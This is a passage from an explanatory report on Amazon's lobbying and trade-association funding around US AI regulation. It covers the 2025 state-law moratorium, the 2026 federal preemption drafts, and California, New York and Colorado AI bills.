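Critics doubt that companies will keep promises that nobody enforces. When the 2023 commitments came out, James Steyer of the non-profit Common Sense Media said that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Newsweek similarly objected to the accord, arguing that morality was a poor tool for regulating AI companies, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* calls for verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith". Amazon, for example, promised outside testing in 2023 and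 compute credits in 2024, but the commitments named no auditor, and NIST's membership list does not show what any member has contributed.

Another concern is that companies gain influence over future rules without taking on obligations. The consortium's zero drafts are the clearest case, since members can help write standards that may later apply to their own products. Amazon's influence there is probably limited, because it is one of about 190 members, including safety organisations such as METR and the Future of Life Institute. But the standards could matter a great deal to Amazon, because AWS is a large supplier of cloud computing to the federal government, and a voluntary standard becomes binding if Congress writes it into law or an agency makes it a condition of a contract.

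## Where do Amazon and its trade groups stand on state AI laws?

Amazon has complained about conflicting state AI rules but has said little in public about particular state bills. Several trade associations it funds asked the White House for federal preemption in 2025, and one of them, INCOMPAS, lobbied for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

### Amazon's own words and money

Sources disagree on whether Amazon's main statement on state AI laws, its March 2025 comment to the White House, asked for federal preemption. Dinesh says it did. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* quotes its complaint about a "growing patchwork of approaches to AI regulation" but finds that Amazon did not explicitly ask for preemption. The two readings may differ mostly in wording, since a single national standard can replace state rules only if federal law overrides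 them.

In June 2025, Amazon's chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, warned that regulation could limit progress in AI, PYMNTS reports. He was talking about "regulation of any kind", so the remark does not show whether Amazon would prefer rules from Congress or from the states.

Amazon's state lobbying is easier to measure in total than by subject. In its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement*, the company reports spending about $1.73 million on lobbying in California in 2025, $1.41 million in Washington state, $956,000 in New York and $67,000 in Colorado. The New York figure is about $80,000 a month. In late 2023, Amazon was spending roughly $60,000 a month there, more than its large technology rivals, and lobbying on more than a dozen bills ahead of a legislative session that would cover AI, data privacy and warehouse conditions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Pours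 Lobbying Dollars Into New York on Tech, Labor Bills* (2023).

Amazon gives company money to state politicians, which it does not do in federal elections. In 2025 it gave $375,000 each to the Democratic and Republican governors' associations, and $155,000 to each party's association of attorneys general, who enforce many state AI laws. It also gave $125,000 to each of the two main parties in California. This even split looks more like an effort to stay on good terms with whoever wins than support for a particular AI policy. Amazon also gave $250 to Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety bill, but that is too little to mean much.

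### What the trade associations asked for

Amazon publishes a list of the US organisations that received $10,000 or more through its Public Policy Office during the year. The 2025 list includes TechNet, NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), INCOMPAS and the US Chamber of Commerce. BSA, a software trade association, is not on it, although it could have received a smaller payment or one from another department. Amazon does not disclose how much it paid each group.

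TechNet (2025) made one of the more detailed requests in its AI Action Plan comment, asking for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards were in place. The proposal would have left states some room to regulate high-risk consumer uses where existing law had gaps. TechNet also proposed that companies share information about national security risks with the government in exchange for federal rules that would override restrictive state ones.

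CCIA similarly wanted federal law to fully override state rules on frontier models and let states deal with gaps and local concerns, according to Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape*. CTIA (2025), the wireless industry's association, which Amazon also pays, asked the administration to endorse preemption of state AI laws.

Not every group asked for a federal override of state AI laws. NetChoice's *Request for Information on an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Hedger, 2025) recommends a national privacy law that would override state privacy laws, but its six main recommendations do not include an override of state AI laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) opened its comment by arguing generally against overregulation and cited its earlier proposal to review existing laws and fill only the gaps.

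In October 2025, CCIA's *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025) urged the administration to work with Congress on "at least partially preempting" state AI regulation. CCIA added that federal law, where it applied, should set maximum as well as minimum requirements, because states could otherwise keep adding their own. TechNet's top federal priority for 2026 was still to avoid a jumble of state AI laws, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026).

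### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. This was broader than what TechNet and CCIA had requested, covering far more than frontier models. The moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles, according to an analysis by the consumer group Public Citizen cited in Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

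The main evidence that Amazon lobbied for the ban is a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources. According to PYMNTS's retelling, *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, lobbyists for the technology companies were pressing the Senate to adopt the ban. Chip Pickering, a former congressman who is chief executive of INCOMPAS, lobbied for it on behalf of members including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and called it "the right policy at the right time for American leadership".

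AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI* attributes the lobbying to INCOMPAS and notes that none of the four companies would comment. It is well established that Amazon funded a group that lobbied for the moratorium, but the claim that Amazon's own lobbyists did so depends on anonymous sources. Amazon's federal filing doesn't confirm the claim because it lists the budget bill without naming any provision.

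Some of the campaign had no visible link to Amazon. Obsolete reports that American Edge, a group Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars, planned a seven-figure advertising campaign for the moratorium. The group is not on Amazon's payment list.

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium. The Consumer Federation of America, which is on Amazon's list, called it "worse for the American people, and better for AI companies", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill and passed the rest of the bill the same day, according to TIME's *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

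### The executive order and the attempts of 2026

Supporters of preemption tried again within months. By August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). The article mentions Amazon only as a member of the Chamber of Progress, whose director of state government relations said lawmakers "should be inviting innovation, not driving it away from the state".

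Congressional leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, then dropped the idea after state legislators and attorneys general objected. Amazon lobbied on that bill, but may have done so because of its many provisions on military purchasing and cloud computing.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted by WLF. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so general preemption still required Congress to act. Amazon does not appear to have taken a public position on the order.

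In a January 2026 coalition letter, Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative advocacy group, and its co-signatories asked Congress to temporarily preempt state AI laws while it worked on a lasting national law. The signatories included the Abundance Institute, the American Consumer Institute and Americans for Tax Reform, all of which Amazon paid in 2025. This is weak evidence of Amazon's position, because all three groups favour light regulation in general and Amazon may have been paying them for work on taxes or antitrust.

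The White House sent Congress a four-page framework on 20 March, asking it to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls the framework thin on details. In June, the administration offered to support online safety bills, including the NO FAKES Act, in return for preemption, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Amazon was already lobbying on NO FAKES, so later mentions of the bill in its filings could also cover talks about preemption.

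The draft Great American AI Act, from the same month, would bar states for three years from regulating AI model development and set federal rules on areas including cybersecurity and catastrophic risks. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Amazon has not announced a position on the draft.

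By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Amazon's complaints about a patchwork of state laws do not show whether it would accept strict federal regulation in exchange for preemption.

### Four state bills

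| Bill | Central duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of very large models must take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut a model down | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers must write safety protocols and report serious incidents | Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weakened version in December 2025 |
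| Colorado AI Act | Developers and users of high-risk systems must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024; legislators later delayed its start to June 2026 |

California's **SB 1047** would have affected Amazon as a cloud provider even if none of its own models had been large enough to be covered. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut off their access. TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) opposed the bill. They argued that its standard of care was too vague and that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the models. Governor Newsom vetoed it partly because it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

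It is unclear whether Amazon lobbied on SB 1047 in its own name. California requires companies to list the bills they lobby on, but not their position or how much they spent on each one. Amazon's filings also take some work to find. CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks the state legislature, has linked about 20 differently named entries to the company. In 2025 Amazon gave $50,000 to TechNet's California political committee and $20,000 to CalChamber's, in addition to paying the associations themselves. Both associations opposed the bill.

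**SB 53**, the lighter successor, imposes no duties on cloud providers and relies mainly on disclosure. The Chamber of Progress opposed it as a burden on innovation. In a letter to congressional leaders, Representative Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, noted that Anthropic had endorsed the law, Meta had called it "a positive step" and OpenAI was pleased that it made room for future federal standards. Amazon has not made a comparable statement. It had published a safety framework for its own frontier models in February 2025, so it already had experience with at least part of what SB 53 requires.

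NetChoice lobbied against the RAISE Act in the New York legislature and then urged Governor Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). NetChoice had told the White House that regulators should not try to predict how people might misuse a technology and should step in only when problems develop. The RAISE Act conflicts with that view because it is meant to prevent disasters that have not happened yet.

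A group of technology companies and academic institutions also opposed the bill, paying for advertisements against it, according to Field's *New York's AI Safety Bill Weakened*. Hochul secured changes that brought the act closer to SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) singles out Alphabet and Meta for concentrating their spending on bills like RAISE. It does not name Amazon, whose large New York lobbying budget also covers warehouses and deliveries.

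**The Colorado AI Act** applies to companies that develop or use AI systems to help make decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, so it could affect Amazon both as an employer and as a seller of AI tools. The Colorado Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, both on Amazon's list, criticised it as too broad and too costly for smaller businesses. Amazon's own position is unclear. In 2025, the year the act was delayed, Amazon gave $60,000 in total to four Colorado political committees.

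### One national rule or many state rules?

TechNet argues that AI companies rarely operate in only one state, and that state bills define AI differently and require different disclosures. It counted nearly 700 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2024. CCIA tracked more than 1,100 in 2025, and nearly 200 of them passed. CCIA says each additional set of rules raises costs, diverts money from developing the technology and makes it harder for new companies to enter the market.

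These arguments apply better to Colorado's law than to California's or New York's. A small company that uses AI to screen job applicants could fall under the Colorado act, although businesses with fewer than 50 employees are exempt from some of its duties. California's SB 53 and the final version of New York's RAISE Act apply their main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they barely affect start-ups.

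The two laws also overlap more than they conflict. New York requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days, so a company that meets New York's deadline will usually meet California's too. The cost of filing two reports is trivial for a company of Amazon's size.

In October 2025, CCIA wrote that it had "not identified specific regulations that are already in effect" that harmed AI development. Its evidence was mostly proposed rules, including a draft California privacy regulation that would have required risk assessments for all AI training. The state narrowed that regulation before adopting it. The episode shows that states can propose very broad rules, but that companies can get them changed without Congress.

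Opponents of preemption usually reply that Congress has nothing ready to replace the state laws. Matsui wrote in November 2025 that Congress had not yet enacted any comprehensive AI safety or accountability law. The proposals of 2026 remained drafts. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from civil society groups, accepts that some parts of the House draft are worthwhile but says Congress could pass them without a ban on state regulation.

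In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), state lawmakers also argue that AI is already harming children, workers, artists and consumers. This is a good argument against the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked laws on deepfakes, for example. It is a weaker defence of SB 53 and RAISE, which mainly concern catastrophes that have not yet occurred. A federal law limited to frontier models, as TechNet and CCIA first proposed, would leave most laws on present harms in place.

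Another argument for state laws is that states can try different policies and learn from the results. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* makes this argument, although the think tank is on Amazon's payment list. California's experience partly supports the argument. After the veto of SB 1047, legislators wrote a narrower bill that some of the affected companies accepted, and New York then moved its own law closer to California's. A moratorium passed in 2024 would probably have prevented both laws.

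### How much can be attributed to Amazon?

Amazon says it may not agree with every position of the groups it funds, but believes its support "will help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests". Both statements are plausible. Amazon funds hundreds of groups, including chambers of commerce, universities and consumer groups, and some of them disagree about AI. INCOMPAS lobbied for the moratorium while the Consumer Federation of America fought it, so Amazon's payments can't all be read as endorsements of the groups' positions.

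Amazon's payments to trade associations are better evidence of its views than its payments to think tanks or consumer groups, because much of a trade association's work is lobbying for its members. The evidence is stronger when an association's request matches something Amazon has said itself. On this basis, Amazon probably favours a single national framework for frontier models. There is weaker evidence that it wanted a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI rules, and very little evidence of what it thought of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

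Knowing the size of the payments would help, since a group's main funder usually has more influence than one of its many members. In a recent dispute unrelated to AI, a coalition called New York Delivers ran advertisements against a New York City bill on delivery work and presented itself as a voice for small businesses and workers. State disclosures suggest that Amazon paid for most of the campaign, according to New York Focus' *Amazon Quietly Bankrolled $5 Million Campaign Against NYC Delivery Bill* (2026). There is no similar evidence that Amazon was the main funder of any campaign against a state AI law.

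### Anthropic's different course

Amazon has invested in Anthropic, but the two companies do not share a position on state laws. Anthropic did not mention preemption in its AI Action Plan comment, according to Obsolete, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reports that Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time in July 2025, a month after the legislature passed the RAISE Act.

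Amazon and Anthropic may agree more on the need for a federal standard than on what states should do until there is one. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that it would prefer a federal standard but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. It also had less to lose from the law than many companies, because it was already publishing a safety framework and test results for its models. Amazon has not said what states should do while Congress is still debating. It had invested in Anthropic but was also funding the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53.
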